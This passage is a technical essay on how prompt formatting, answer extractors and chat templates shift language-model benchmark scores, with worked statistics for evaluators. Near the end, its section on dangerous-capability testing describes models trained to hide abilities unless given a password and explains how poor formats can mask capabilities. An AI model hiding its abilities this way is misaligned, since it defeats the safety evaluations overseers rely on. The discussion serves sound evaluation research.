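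*When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) ranked 11 open models on MMLU, then reordered the answer options, replaced their letters with symbols, or switched to the cloze formulation. It reports that models moved by up to eight places in the ranking. Of the three changes, only replacing the letters with symbols is a formatting change in the narrow sense.

One of their tables shows an even bigger jump. When the correct answer was always option A, Llama-2-7B rose from last place, with 41.8%, to first, with 66.4%. When the correct answer was always D, it scored 23.4%. Llama-2-7B evidently favored A, and a program that answered A every time would have scored 100% on the first version. Testers should look for this bias, but they wouldn't use such a test to rank models.

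Alzahrani and colleagues found that the ranking hardly changed when they removed the subject's name from the instruction or ended the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:". A large drop in rank can also reflect a small difference in score. On three subjects with shuffled options, Yi-6B fell from third to ninth, but only 1.6 points separated ninth place from seventh. Hua and colleagues found that scoring with a model judge made rankings more consistent across templates.

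### Choosing a rule for the comparison

A tester who knows that the format can change the winner still has to decide which formats to use. Suppose two models have these scores, in percent:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Format 1 | 78 | 71 |
| Format 2 | 62 | 73 |
| Format 3 | 61 | 69 |

Suppose also that A's developer recommends format 1 and B's developer recommends format 3. The winner then depends on the rule.

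| Rule | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format 1 for both | 78 | 71 | A, by 7 |
| Format 2 for both | 62 | 73 | B, by 11 |
| Each developer's preferred format | 78 | 69 | A, by 9 |
| Best format for each model | 78 | 73 | A, by 5 |
| Average over the three formats | 67 | 71 | B, by 4 |

**One fixed format** takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, and a leaderboard can add a new model without rerunning the old ones. It also prevents anyone from tuning the format to favor a particular model. But the choice of format can decide the result, as it does here between formats 1 and 2. It may also favor a model that happened to be trained on that format. Mizrahi and colleagues cite evidence that models do better on instructions they saw in training.

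**Each developer's preferred format**, including its chat template, tests a model under the conditions its developer intended, which are probably close to how customers will use it. However, developers want high scores, and one may have tried far more formats than another. Some don't disclose their prompts at all. Mizrahi and colleagues list the reports on LLaMA, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini among those that left out the instruction templates. If a preferred prompt also contains extra exemplars or advice, the models' prompts differ in more than format.

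Using **the best format for each model** makes sense for a company that will build one product and can tune its prompt. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend it for this purpose, and advise checking the winning prompt on new questions to correct for luck. That check doesn't remove the advantage of trying more formats. Suppose two models are equally good and their scores vary across formats with a standard deviation of 3 points. If a team tries ten formats on its own model and one on the rival, its model will lead by about 4.6 points on average, even with no measurement error. A fair comparison therefore requires trying the same number of formats on each model.

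**The average over a sample of formats** depends less on any one choice of format, and Mizrahi and colleagues recommend it to developers who are presenting a new model. It takes more compute, and the result depends on which formats are in the sample, so a model can lose because it does badly in formats that hardly anyone uses. Results can also differ widely from those under the previous rule. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B-Instruct tied for first place with 74% on its best prompt but averaged only 17% over all the paraphrases.

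Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score, which multiplies the best score by a penalty for the gap between the best and the average:

combined score = best × (1 − (best − average))

In the example, Model A gets 0.78 × (1 − 0.11) = 0.69 and Model B gets 0.73 × (1 − 0.02) = 0.72, so B scores higher. The formula is a reasonable compromise for a product whose users write their own prompts, but its weighting is arbitrary.

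For a general ranking, the average over a shared sample of ordinary formats seems the best default, as long as the tester also reports the gap in each format. In the example, A's lead over B is 7, −11 and −8 points, with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 9.6. If the three formats are a random sample from many, the standard error of the mean is 9.6/√3, or 5.6 points, so B's average lead is weak evidence that B would also lead on average across other formats. Bringing the standard error down to 2 points would take about 23 formats. If all the gaps had been close to −4, three formats might have been enough, even if both models' scores had risen and fallen together by a lot from format to format.

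### Improvements over a badly formatted baseline

A team that proposes a new prompt or training method usually also prepares the baseline for comparison. It has much more reason to refine the prompt for its own method than the baseline's, so part of the reported gain may come from formatting. For example, relabelling "Q:" may have contributed to Fu and colleagues' best score.

To separate the two effects, a tester can run both methods in both formats. Here is an invented example, in percent.

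| | Old format | New format |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52 | 58 |
| New method | 59 | 60 |

A paper that compared the baseline in the old format with the method in the new one would report a gain of 8 points, but 6 of those points come from the format alone. The method adds 2 points in the new format and 7 in the old one, so it may be useful mainly for compensating for a poor format. In a related recommendation, Sclar and colleagues advise researchers to measure the spread in scores across formats when they compare their systems with unmodified models.

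The same problem affects research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model is trained on problems whose answers a program can check. In a 2025 essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers that reported gains from such training. Most of the papers gave the model a score before training that was well below its score in the developer's release or in a standardized evaluation. In several cases, even the trained model scored below the untrained model's results in those other evaluations. The likely causes they list include answer format and parsing, sampling temperature, and output limits.

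The most surprising of the seven papers reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, even when the rewards were random or favored wrong answers. Graphcore Research's summary of the paper, *Spurious Rewards*, gives the disputed baseline as 49.4% in the paper and 64.3% in the other evaluation. The next table uses the gains quoted by Chandak and colleagues to show how much the choice of baseline matters.

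| Reward | Reported gain, in points | Implied final score, in percent | Gain over 64.3%, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 78.2 | 13.9 |
| Wrong answers | 24.6 | 74.0 | 9.7 |
| Random | 21.4 | 70.8 | 6.5 |
| Answer format only | 16.4 | 65.8 | 1.5 |

The last column probably understates the gains from training, because it compares scores from two different set-ups. The set-up that gave the untrained model 64.3% might have raised the trained models' scores too. A fair test would run every model in the same improved set-up. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release their trained models and individual outputs, which would make this possible. Without that test, the higher baseline is a good reason to doubt the size of the gains, but it doesn't show that they are false.

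*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, later work by the team behind the disputed Spurious Rewards paper, reports that using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt. If that means percentage points, as in the team's other results, the gain is almost as large as the one from training the model on random rewards.

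Format doesn't explain all of the gains, however. Another of the seven papers, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), included an experiment that rewarded the model for any answer the program could parse, right or wrong. Accuracy on some math tests, including MATH-500, kept improving after the share of answers in the required `\boxed{}` had levelled off, so at least part of that improvement must have come from something other than learning to use the box.

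### Scoring the same outputs twice

In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) avoided mixed set-ups by generating new outputs from publicly released models. Lyu compared four 7-billion-parameter models trained with reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics, with their base models. All three tests (MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, and ARC-Challenge) were outside the training domain. Lyu scored every output twice, first with answer extractors copied from public code and then with a single extractor that accepts a clearly stated answer in a box or in the text.

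The part of a gain that disappears under the second extractor is the format gain:

format gain = gain with the original extractor − gain with the second extractor

For one pair of models on ARC-Challenge, the gain was 30.6 points with an extractor that looked only in the box and 9.8 points with the second extractor on the same outputs. The format gain was therefore 20.8 points, or 68% of the total. Across all comparisons that showed a clear gain and that the second extractor could read, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so the format gain made up 82% of the total.

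The base models usually stated their answers in ordinary sentences, and training taught them to use the box. Asking for the box in the prompt lowered the format share only slightly, to 79%. Lyu also had language models read a sample of the responses in place of the second extractor, which gave a share of 77%.

The measured gain may be very small when the extractor can read answers from ordinary sentences. On the ARC-Challenge outputs above, an extractor that also took letters from the text gave a gain of 1.0 point, while one that required a line beginning "Answer:" gave a loss of 1.8 points. Across all combinations of models, tests and prompts, the highest and lowest gains from the same outputs differed by a median of 15 points, depending on the extractor.

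These percentages don't apply directly to published results, because Lyu wrote the prompts and chose which extractors to use on which tests. The four pairs also come from one family of releases. On a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different method, nearly all of the gain remained under the second extractor, and the format share was 2% (95% interval −19% to 20%). The base model in that pair already put its answers in the box when prompted to.

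Lyu recommends that papers name their extractor and report how often it finds an answer in the base model's outputs. A team can measure that rate before training and, if it is low, should fix the baseline's prompt or the extractor first. Otherwise, training could raise the score just by teaching the model where to put its answer.

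## Which models are sensitive, and what reduces it

Lyu's results suggest that a model's training affects how much its score depends on format. Before testing, size, tuning, exemplars and chat templates all give some indication of whether a model is sensitive, though each has exceptions.

### Size

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared small open models with two much larger ones. They built their formats from a grammar like that of Sclar and colleagues and gave every model two examples in the same format as the question. The table shows averages over ten classification and multiple-choice tasks, with accuracy in percent and the other columns in points.

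| Model | Accuracy | Standard deviation across formats | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.3 | 5.2 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.5 | 5.8 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

GPT-4.1's spread was a sixth of Qwen2.5-7B's, although it was only 2 points more accurate. High accuracy can reduce spread because it leaves scores little room to vary, but a 2-point difference doesn't explain this gap. On some individual tasks, the large models' spread still reached 8 to 10 points.

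The way small models write their answers may account for part of the difference. Seleznyov and colleagues accept a written answer only if it matches the key exactly after some cleanup. Across their 52 tasks, Gemma-2-9B's scores had a standard deviation of 16 points with written answers and 1.5 points when the harness ranked the options by probability. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 7 and 2. Seleznyov and colleagues recommend ranking by probability where possible. Hua and colleagues found that scores for written answers varied less when another model judged them. Both results would make sense if much of the variation is in how a model phrases its answer, since exact matching can reject a correct answer for its phrasing and a judge model can accept it.

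*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* concludes that larger models are no less sensitive to formatting, but its results are mixed. From Llama-3.1-8B to the 70B model, the spread fell slightly on MMLU and rose on CommonsenseQA, where the unusual prompts pushed the larger model's scores far below what would be expected. GPT-4o had the largest MMLU spread, at 45.6 points, compared with 3.2 for GPT-4.1 in the other study. Differences in formats and scoring between the two studies probably explain most of that gap, since it seems unlikely that one OpenAI model is fourteen times as sensitive as another.

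Even studies of the same models disagree. Cao and colleagues, cited in Sadrieh's *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), found that the standard deviation across differently worded prompts rose from 13.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model to 15.6 for the 70-billion-parameter one. An early comparison by He and colleagues (2024) found GPT-4 steadier than GPT-3.5, but both models are now outdated.

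A much larger model is usually less sensitive to changes among ordinary formats, but an unusual format can still affect its results. Sensitivity also depends on question difficulty. In the human check by Hua and colleagues, template changes altered Gemma-2-9B's answers far more often on GPQA Diamond than on the easier ARC-Challenge, so a format check on an easy benchmark may miss sensitivity that appears on a harder one.

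### Base models and tuned models

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models under five layouts that differed only in letter case, single or double colons, and option labels such as "A." or "A)". They measured how the model combined the words of each question rather than counting changed answers.

Their method starts from *v*, the log-odds that the model gives the correct answer. It hides some of the words behind a placeholder and computes *v* again, for every possible selection of words. The interaction between two words is the effect they have together beyond their separate effects. For "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, it is

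*I* = *v*(both) − *v*("green" only) − *v*("hand" only) + *v*(neither)

Larger groups of words have interactions of the same kind. The method scales these values, keeps the strong ones, and compares each interaction under two layouts. If its value is *a* in one layout and *b* in the other, the change is

|*a* − *b*| / ((|*a*| + |*b*|)/2)

The change score for an interaction is 0 if its value stays the same and 2 if it switches sign. In one of the paper's examples, a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction of "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61, which scores 0.03. The interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06, which scores 2. The sensitivity score is the average of these change scores over interactions, questions and pairs of layouts.

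| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.66 | 1.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.75 | 1.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.56 | 1.50 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| OLMoE-7B | 1.71 | 1.72 |

Nearly every tuned model was less sensitive than its base version, though OLMoE-7B was an exception. Qin and colleagues suggest that models learn the template's purpose from tuning on instructions and dialogues, which lets them focus on the question.

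They also conclude that sensitivity falls with size. The tuned Qwen2.5 models fit this well, dropping from 1.68 at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.27 at 72 billion, but the tuned OLMo-2 models hardly changed between 7 billion (1.63) and 32 billion (1.62). Newer models were not always less sensitive. Qwen2-7B scored 1.37, while its successor, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 1.57.

Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, were more sensitive than ordinary models with a similar number of active parameters. Qin and colleagues think changing the layout may send the same words through different parts of the network.

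These scores don't measure how many points a model's accuracy could change. Even when the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the strong interactions changed substantially. But the scores tend to be lower for models that give more consistent answers, so they're reasonable evidence about which kinds of model are more sensitive.

Tuning protects a model against some prompt changes more than others. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) asked four families of tuned models the same questions in many versions and measured the share of versions that produced the most common answer. On questions with a correct answer, the share was 87.3% when they varied the layout and 93.8% when they reworded the instruction. The models also differed in which changes affected them most, so a model's consistency under rewording is a poor guide to its consistency under a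 new layout.

### Exemplars

In experiments by Qin and colleagues, adding one exemplar lowered most models' sensitivity considerably, and adding a second and third lowered it further, but by less. This may be because one solved example is enough to show the model what an answer should look like. But the prompts with exemplars also included an added instruction to give only the letter of the best option, which could have caused some of the drop. Adding that instruction to the prompt without exemplars would show how much.

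Su and colleagues found that, on two classification tasks, models remained sensitive to the separator between exemplars as the number of exemplars grew. This is compatible with the other result, because a prompt without exemplars has no exemplar separator. Each exemplar gives the model more information about the expected answer but adds a boundary that the model has to recognize. A tester who adds exemplars to reduce sensitivity to formatting should separate them clearly.

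### Models trained to reason

Models that reason at length before answering can fail in a different way, by giving no readable answer to a prompt that suits ordinary chat models. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, Manik and Wang (2026) tested seven open models with three kinds of prompt: a plain question, a request for reasoning, and worked examples. They did not vary the layout within each kind. The table shows scores, in percent, for Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning with the plain question. The lenient score comes from a program that searches the whole response for a likely answer.

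| Benchmark | Token cap | Strict score | Lenient score | No answer found by the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 256 | 30.3 | 84.9 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K | 512 | 4.2 | 45.4 | 95.8 |
| MATH, three easiest levels | 1,024 | 3.8 | 45.0 | 0.0 |

On GSM8K, the model's responses averaged about 2,000 characters (roughly 500 tokens), so most probably hit the cap. The ARC-Challenge and MATH results seem more misleading for anyone who relies on parse rates, because the strict rule always extracted something and what it extracted was usually wrong.

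These models also seem to do worse when told to give only an answer. In a separate test on 500 ARC-Challenge questions, Manik and Wang let four models write up to four short steps, followed by a marked answer line. The average strict score rose from 57.9% to 89.3%. Because this test changed the instruction, it provides little evidence about separators or labels. Still, testers should settle the token cap and the answer line before studying smaller details.

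Scores also vary randomly between runs, because testers usually sample a reasoning model's answers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models with 20 random seeds each on three math tests and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. One of the tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, so each question is worth 3.3 points. The 15-point figure may be a range rather than a standard deviation, because if the answers to 30 questions vary independently, the standard deviation between runs can't exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points.

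Even the lower figure is large enough to hide most format effects. With a standard deviation of 5 points per run, a tester needs about 8 runs in each format before a 5-point gap equals two standard errors. With a standard deviation of 9 points, the tester needs about 26. Someone who ran AIME once with a blank line and once without could easily mistake an effect of the seed for an effect of the blank line.

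### Using, omitting or mismatching a chat template

A chat template should help a model that was trained on it and may hurt one that wasn't. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on base models in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They first gave several models 500 math problems with no template and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response tried to answer or just continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time without a template, while the Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with a suitable one.

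Liu and colleagues then scored two Qwen2.5-Math models on five math tests. The Qwen template wraps the problem in chat markers and asks for step-by-step reasoning with the answer in a box. DeepSeek's R1 template describes a conversation in which an assistant puts its reasoning and answer between tags. Scores are in percent.

| Prompt | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 1.5B, average of five tests | 7B, MATH-500 | 7B, average of five tests |
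|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four exemplars | 50.4 | 19.7 | 61.6 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 21.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen template | 33.0 | 24.2 | 50.6 | 26.5 |
| No template | 61.8 | 33.1 | 69.0 | 38.2 |

Both models did best with the bare problem. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data contained questions directly followed by answers, which would make the bare problem the most familiar format. The data is unpublished, so this is a guess. Dropping the Qwen template also removes the instruction to reason and box the answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the markers.

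The 7B model scored zero with the R1 template but solved 69% of the same 500 problems without a template, so the zero can't reflect its mathematical ability. The model must have either failed to answer or answered in a way the scorer did not accept.

*Spurious Rewards*, whose results are disputed, started from a baseline of 49.4% for the same 7B model on MATH-500, close to the 50.6% here with the Qwen template. Training that raised the score from 50.6% to 69.0% would only have matched the untrained model's score with no template. Liu and colleagues warn more generally that a mismatched template can destroy a model's performance, and that reinforcement learning then rebuilds it.

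*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) also found that the template significantly changed Qwen2.5-32B-Base's scores, and it used no template for that model's main results.

Omitting the template can help in other settings too. Westerhoff and colleagues tested each model on 200 math questions with and without the template, keeping their one worked example in the prompt. The template lowered accuracy for all six models, usually substantially. If this test kept the study's 50-token cap, the models probably ran out of tokens because the template led them to explain their answers as they would in a chat. A higher cap could reverse the result. In vLLM's run, the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B came within a point of its published MMLU score with the template on.

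For a tuned model with enough tokens to finish its answer, the developer's template is a sensible starting point. For a base model, the tester should try the bare question, few-shot examples and a template on a small sample, and read the outputs before choosing.

### The newest models

Frontier models have had little testing for sensitivity to formatting. Romanou and colleagues found small average gaps for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but they tried only a few changes at the start and end of multiple-choice prompts. None of the studies discussed here varied separators, labels or spacing on the strongest models of late 2026, so it is an extrapolation to assume that layout no longer affects them.

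A tester can quickly check a model's sensitivity to formatting by asking it 200 questions from the real benchmark in two ordinary layouts and counting the answers that flip between right and wrong. The gap between the two scores can't be larger than the share of questions that flip. If 4 of the 200 flip, the true share is probably below 5%, so the two layouts' scores on the full benchmark probably differ by less than 5 percentage points. If 30 flip, the tester should run a larger set of formats. When answers are sampled, some flips happen by chance, and running one layout twice shows about how many.

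### Remedies for the test

Some remedies make the test a more accurate measure of the existing model. Others improve the model or the system around it, which is useful to the people who run it but changes what the test measures. For example, suppose a model answers a question correctly in two formats out of three. Averaging the scores gives it two thirds of a point, a fair estimate of how it would do in a format chosen at random. Taking a majority vote gives a full point, but that score is for a new system that asks the model three times.

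Majority voting across formats reduces sensitivity. When Seleznyov and colleagues combined the answers from several formats this way, GPT-4.1's average spread fell from 3.2 to 1.8 points and DeepSeek V3's from 4.5 to 2.8. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 points for each. Voting needs only the written answers, so it is possible with any commercial model, but it requires several calls per question.

Averaging the probabilities across formats worked less well. It significantly reduced the spread for four of eight open models but lowered accuracy, because one bad format can outweigh several good ones. For example, if a question has two options and three formats give the correct one probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05, the average is 0.42 and the system answers wrongly, although a majority vote would have chosen the correct option.

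**Naming the separator** means adding a line to the prompt that states which character divides the exemplars. Su and colleagues reported that this raised Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU accuracy by 14.2 points and reduced the spread across the 30 separators from 23.5 points to about 16. Accuracy rose most with the poor separators, which suggests that the line mainly clarifies an unclear prompt. Adding it is fair as long as every model gets it. A tester can avoid the problem more simply by using a blank line as the separator, and nobody has shown that naming a blank line helps.

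**Batch calibration** corrects for a format that pushes the model towards one answer. The harness averages the probability of each option over a batch of questions and subtracts that average from each prediction. Suppose a format leads a model to give "A" an average probability of 0.7 and "B" 0.3. On a question where it gives "A" 0.6 and "B" 0.4, the corrected values are −0.1 and +0.1, so the answer changes from "A" to "B". The method requires no labels or training. In a comparison by Seleznyov and colleagues, it raised the average accuracy of all eight open models and significantly reduced the spread for six, the best result of the methods tested.

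Calibration assumes that the correct answers are spread fairly evenly over the options. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one answer correct for 90% of the questions, calibration fell behind plain prompting with two exemplars. Real benchmarks can be even more lopsided. Manik and Wang found that the correct answer was "A" for all 500 questions in their prepared version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so calibration would have pushed a model away from the right answer on every question.

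Calibration also requires the option probabilities, which many commercial services withhold, and the model's predictions on other questions, which a user asking a single question doesn't have. A calibrated score can therefore overstate or understate the accuracy its users will get, even when it is a better estimate of the model's knowledge.

### Remedies for the model

Training models on many formats has not reliably made them less sensitive to format. Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned their eight models on data in mixed formats using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Accuracy rose well above that of the prompting methods, but the spread in accuracy across formats fell significantly for only one model, rose for another, and did not change significantly for the other six. Adding a penalty for giving different predictions in different formats made both accuracy and spread worse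 than mixed-format training alone. When the training data came from a different source than the test tasks, accuracy dropped below that of the original model prompted with two exemplars.

Sadrieh looked for a reason in training, using templates that varied the wording more than the layout. Each training example produces a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each parameter. Sadrieh found that for 57% of the parameters in a small Llama model, at least two wordings of the same example produced gradients in opposite directions. Averaging the gradients across wordings cancelled about a fifth of their size.

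One of Sadrieh's two solutions, Prompt-TIES, drops the smallest gradient values, chooses the prevailing direction for each parameter, and averages only the values that agree with it. If three wordings give gradients of +3, +2 and −4 for a parameter, the plain average is about 0.3, while Prompt-TIES gives 2.5. Both solutions roughly halved the variation in a question's score across wordings on the two small models, which have about one billion parameters or fewer. The advantage disappeared on two 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA. Shuffling all the wordings into the training data gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models but did not reliably reduce the variation.

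More consistent answers are not always more accurate. Sadrieh examined six questions on which a conventionally trained model's answers varied most. The Prompt-TIES model gave the same answer under every wording on four of them, but that answer was wrong for at least one of the four.

Choosing a better prompt is of limited use. In the study, on average, 54% of the variation within a question came from wordings that helped on some questions and hurt on others, so no single wording would have removed it. After all the training methods, the gap between the best and worst wordings was still 34% to 57% of a model's average score, depending on the model.

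If a model was trained to answer consistently across prompt formats, evaluators should test it on formats left out of that training. One method in Sadrieh's comparison rewarded the Llama models for giving consistent predictions across wordings. Their predictions became more consistent on the kinds of task and wording they had trained on, but this advantage disappeared on new kinds.

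## What a format-dependent score says about capability, and what to report

When a model's score changes with the prompt format, the tester has to decide what the score should measure before choosing a number to report. Suppose a model scores 48, 51, 53, 54, 55, 55, 56, 57, 59 and 66 percent in ten ordinary formats.

| Question | Number to report |
|---|---|
| What can the model do at best? | The score in the best format, measured again on fresh questions |
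| What will users get? | The average over formats like theirs, with a low quantile |
| Has the model improved? | The average change, with the same formats before and after |

The 66% is only a tentative answer to the first question, because the highest score probably owes something to luck. The average, 55.4%, answers the second question if the ten formats resemble what users write. To answer the third, the tester has to run both versions of the model in the same formats. If a new version scores 60% in a new format, it may have gained 12 points or lost 6, depending on which of the ten earlier scores it is compared with.

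The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, makes the same distinction in *Best Practice* (2026), its guide for outside evaluators. The Network advises evaluators to score all models' outputs by the same criteria. Whether all models should also get the same prompt depends on the goal, because a model's score with a prompt that suits it badly is weak evidence of what it could do with a better one.

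### From a low score to a claim of absence

The first question matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. *Declare and Justify* (2024) infers the usual process from developers' safety plans. Developers identify a route to harm, work out which abilities a model would show before it could cause that harm, and design proxy tasks for those abilities. Then they try to get the model to do the tasks. If it ever succeeds, they stop development or release until they have taken sufficient precautions.

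A low score therefore allows a developer to carry on, and the reasoning behind that decision has three premises:

1. A model that could cause the harm could also do the proxy tasks.
2. A model that could do the proxy tasks would score above the threshold on this test.
3. This model scored below the threshold.

If all three are true, the model can't cause the harm. Format can undermine the second premise. Phi-4 scored 0.7% when Mehta asked for JSON, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% when a harness requested fewer tokens than the service allowed. Neither result was evidence that the model lacked the ability being tested.

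*Declare and Justify* points out a further assumption, that early warning signs appear far enough ahead of the full dangerous ability, in both time and computing power, for evaluators to react. A bad format reduces that time if it hides the early signs in one model, because evaluators may then first see them in a later, more capable one.

How much a low score proves depends on the probability *q* that the test would give a capable model a low score. Suppose the tester starts out thinking it equally likely that the model has the ability and that it doesn't, and that a model without it always scores low. After a low score, the probability that the model has the ability is

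P(able | low score) = *q*/(1 + *q*)

With *q* = 5%, the probability falls from 50% to about 5%. With *q* = 40%, it falls only to 29%.

Testing more formats helps, but it helps less when the formats share a harness, a token cap and an extraction rule, as they usually do. If each of five formats independently had a 40% chance of hiding the ability, all five would hide it only 1% of the time. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that something they share hides the ability in every format. Then *q* is about 11%, and five low scores still leave a 10% probability that the model is capable. At that point, reading the outputs for scoring faults will help more than trying a sixth format.

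A high score needs much less support than a low one. Changing the separator can't give a model the knowledge to solve problems it otherwise couldn't, so a high score in one format is enough to show that the model has the ability, as long as it didn't guess, have access to the answers or benefit from an answer key that favors one option.

Even a model's best score across ordinary formats isn't an upper limit on its capability. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) trained language models to reveal certain capabilities only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring them out without it. Fine-tuning worked best. The experiment shows that a short string with no task content can determine whether an ability appears at all, and a search over colons and line breaks is unlikely to find a password. The results don't show how often ordinary models hide abilities, because these models were trained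 to do so.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. That figure covers techniques such as giving the model tools, or generating several answers and choosing the best. Formatting is a small part of elicitation, but one of the easiest to get right.

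### Does searching for a good format inflate the score?

If a tester tries enough formats, the highest score from the search will eventually overstate the model's accuracy. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 50% in each of 20 formats, and the tester uses 200 questions per format. The standard error of each score is about 3.54 percentage points, and the highest of 20 normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the errors are independent, the highest score will therefore average about 50 + 1.87 × 3.54, or 56.6%.

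If all the formats use the same 200 questions and the results of any two differ on 10% of them, the noise between formats is only 1.6 points, and the expected score of the highest-scoring format falls to about 53%.

Testing the winning format on questions that were not used in the search removes the selection bias. In this example, its expected score on those questions is 50%. A score on 200 new questions still has a standard error of 3.5 points, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

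When formats really differ in accuracy, searching for the best one finds real gains as well as luck. Suppose their true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 3 points and the noise on shared questions is again 1.6 points. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 1.6²), or 3.4 points, and the winner will score about 6.3 points above the average format. About 5 of those points are real and 1.4 are luck. A tester who didn't search would avoid the 1.4-point error but underestimate the model's best performance by 5 points.

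Choosing the best of 20 formats biases the score upward. In a safety test, if even this inflated score falls below the risk threshold, the conclusion that the model is below the threshold is safer. If the score is above the threshold, a fresh set of questions is essential because the inflation could cause a false alarm. When developers advertise a model's abilities, the inflation makes the model look more capable than it is, so readers should always ask for the score on fresh questions.

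### A risk threshold inside the spread

*Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a list of recommendations for AI companies, advises them to set a capability threshold for each type of threat and translate it into a test score. It concedes that this is hard. The task becomes harder when a model scores above the threshold in some prompt formats and below it in others.

Suppose a developer has a 500-question test about laboratory work and treats a score of 60% as the level that calls for stronger safeguards. In the developer's usual format, the model scores 54%, with a 95% interval of 49.6% to 58.4%, so the result looks safely below the threshold.

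The developer then tries 20 formats on half of the questions. The scores range from 47% to 67%, and three are above 60%. On the other half, the highest-scoring format from the first half scores 64%, with an interval from 58% to 70%.

| Measurement | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Usual format, 500 questions | 54% | 49.6% to 58.4% |
| Best of 20 formats, search half | 67% | not meaningful after selection |
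| The same format, fresh half | 64% | 58% to 70% |

The developer can no longer claim that the model is below the 60% threshold, because the interval for the best format extends to 70%. The evidence that the model is above the threshold is also inconclusive. Testing the best format on about 580 fresh questions would reduce the standard error to 2 points, small enough for a 4-point lead over the threshold to be significant.

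The average over the 20 formats, which could easily be 55%, would be the right number for a question about typical users. But someone who wants to misuse the model needs only one format that works, and finding it here took 5,000 short answers, which cost little. The institute's protocol accounts for how much skill, expertise and computing power different kinds of malicious actor have, and almost any of them could change the layout of a prompt.

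Before acting on the 64%, the developer should read some outputs from both ends of the range. The format that scored 47% may have produced unreadable answers, and the one that scored 67% may have contained a clue, such as examples that happened to share an answer pattern with the test.

How the threshold was set also matters. If 60% is what human experts score on the same questions, comparing it with the model's score in its best format seems reasonable. If the developer chose 60% by running older models in the usual format, the format search has changed how accuracy is measured, so the older models need the same search before anyone can compare the results.

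A developer who can't run a full format search on every model can run one only when a model's score in the usual format comes within a set margin of the threshold. In this case, the confirmed best format beat the usual one by 10 points, so the developer might search on a later model of the same kind once it scored 50% in the usual format. This margin comes from only one model, and results from several would be better.

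### Three programs for the same exam

Published scores for the same model have differed by more than 10 points without anyone searching for a better format. In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, noticed that the LLaMA models had much lower MMLU scores there than in the paper that introduced them. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face, which ran the leaderboard, traced the gap to the software. It scored the same models with three programs: the original MMLU code, Stanford's evaluation suite HELM, and the leaderboard's version of lm-eval.

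The prompts looked nearly alike. HELM and lm-eval both put "Question:" before the question. HELM also had an extra space in the opening line, while lm-eval added "Choices:" before the options and left out the line that names the subject. The scoring rules differed more. The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM had the model produce the next token and counted it as correct only if it was the right letter. lm-eval compared the probabilities of complete answers, each with the letter and the option's text.

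The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the eight models.

| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-eval, early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA-65B lost 15 points under lm-eval. Falcon-40B came first there and third under both of the other programs.

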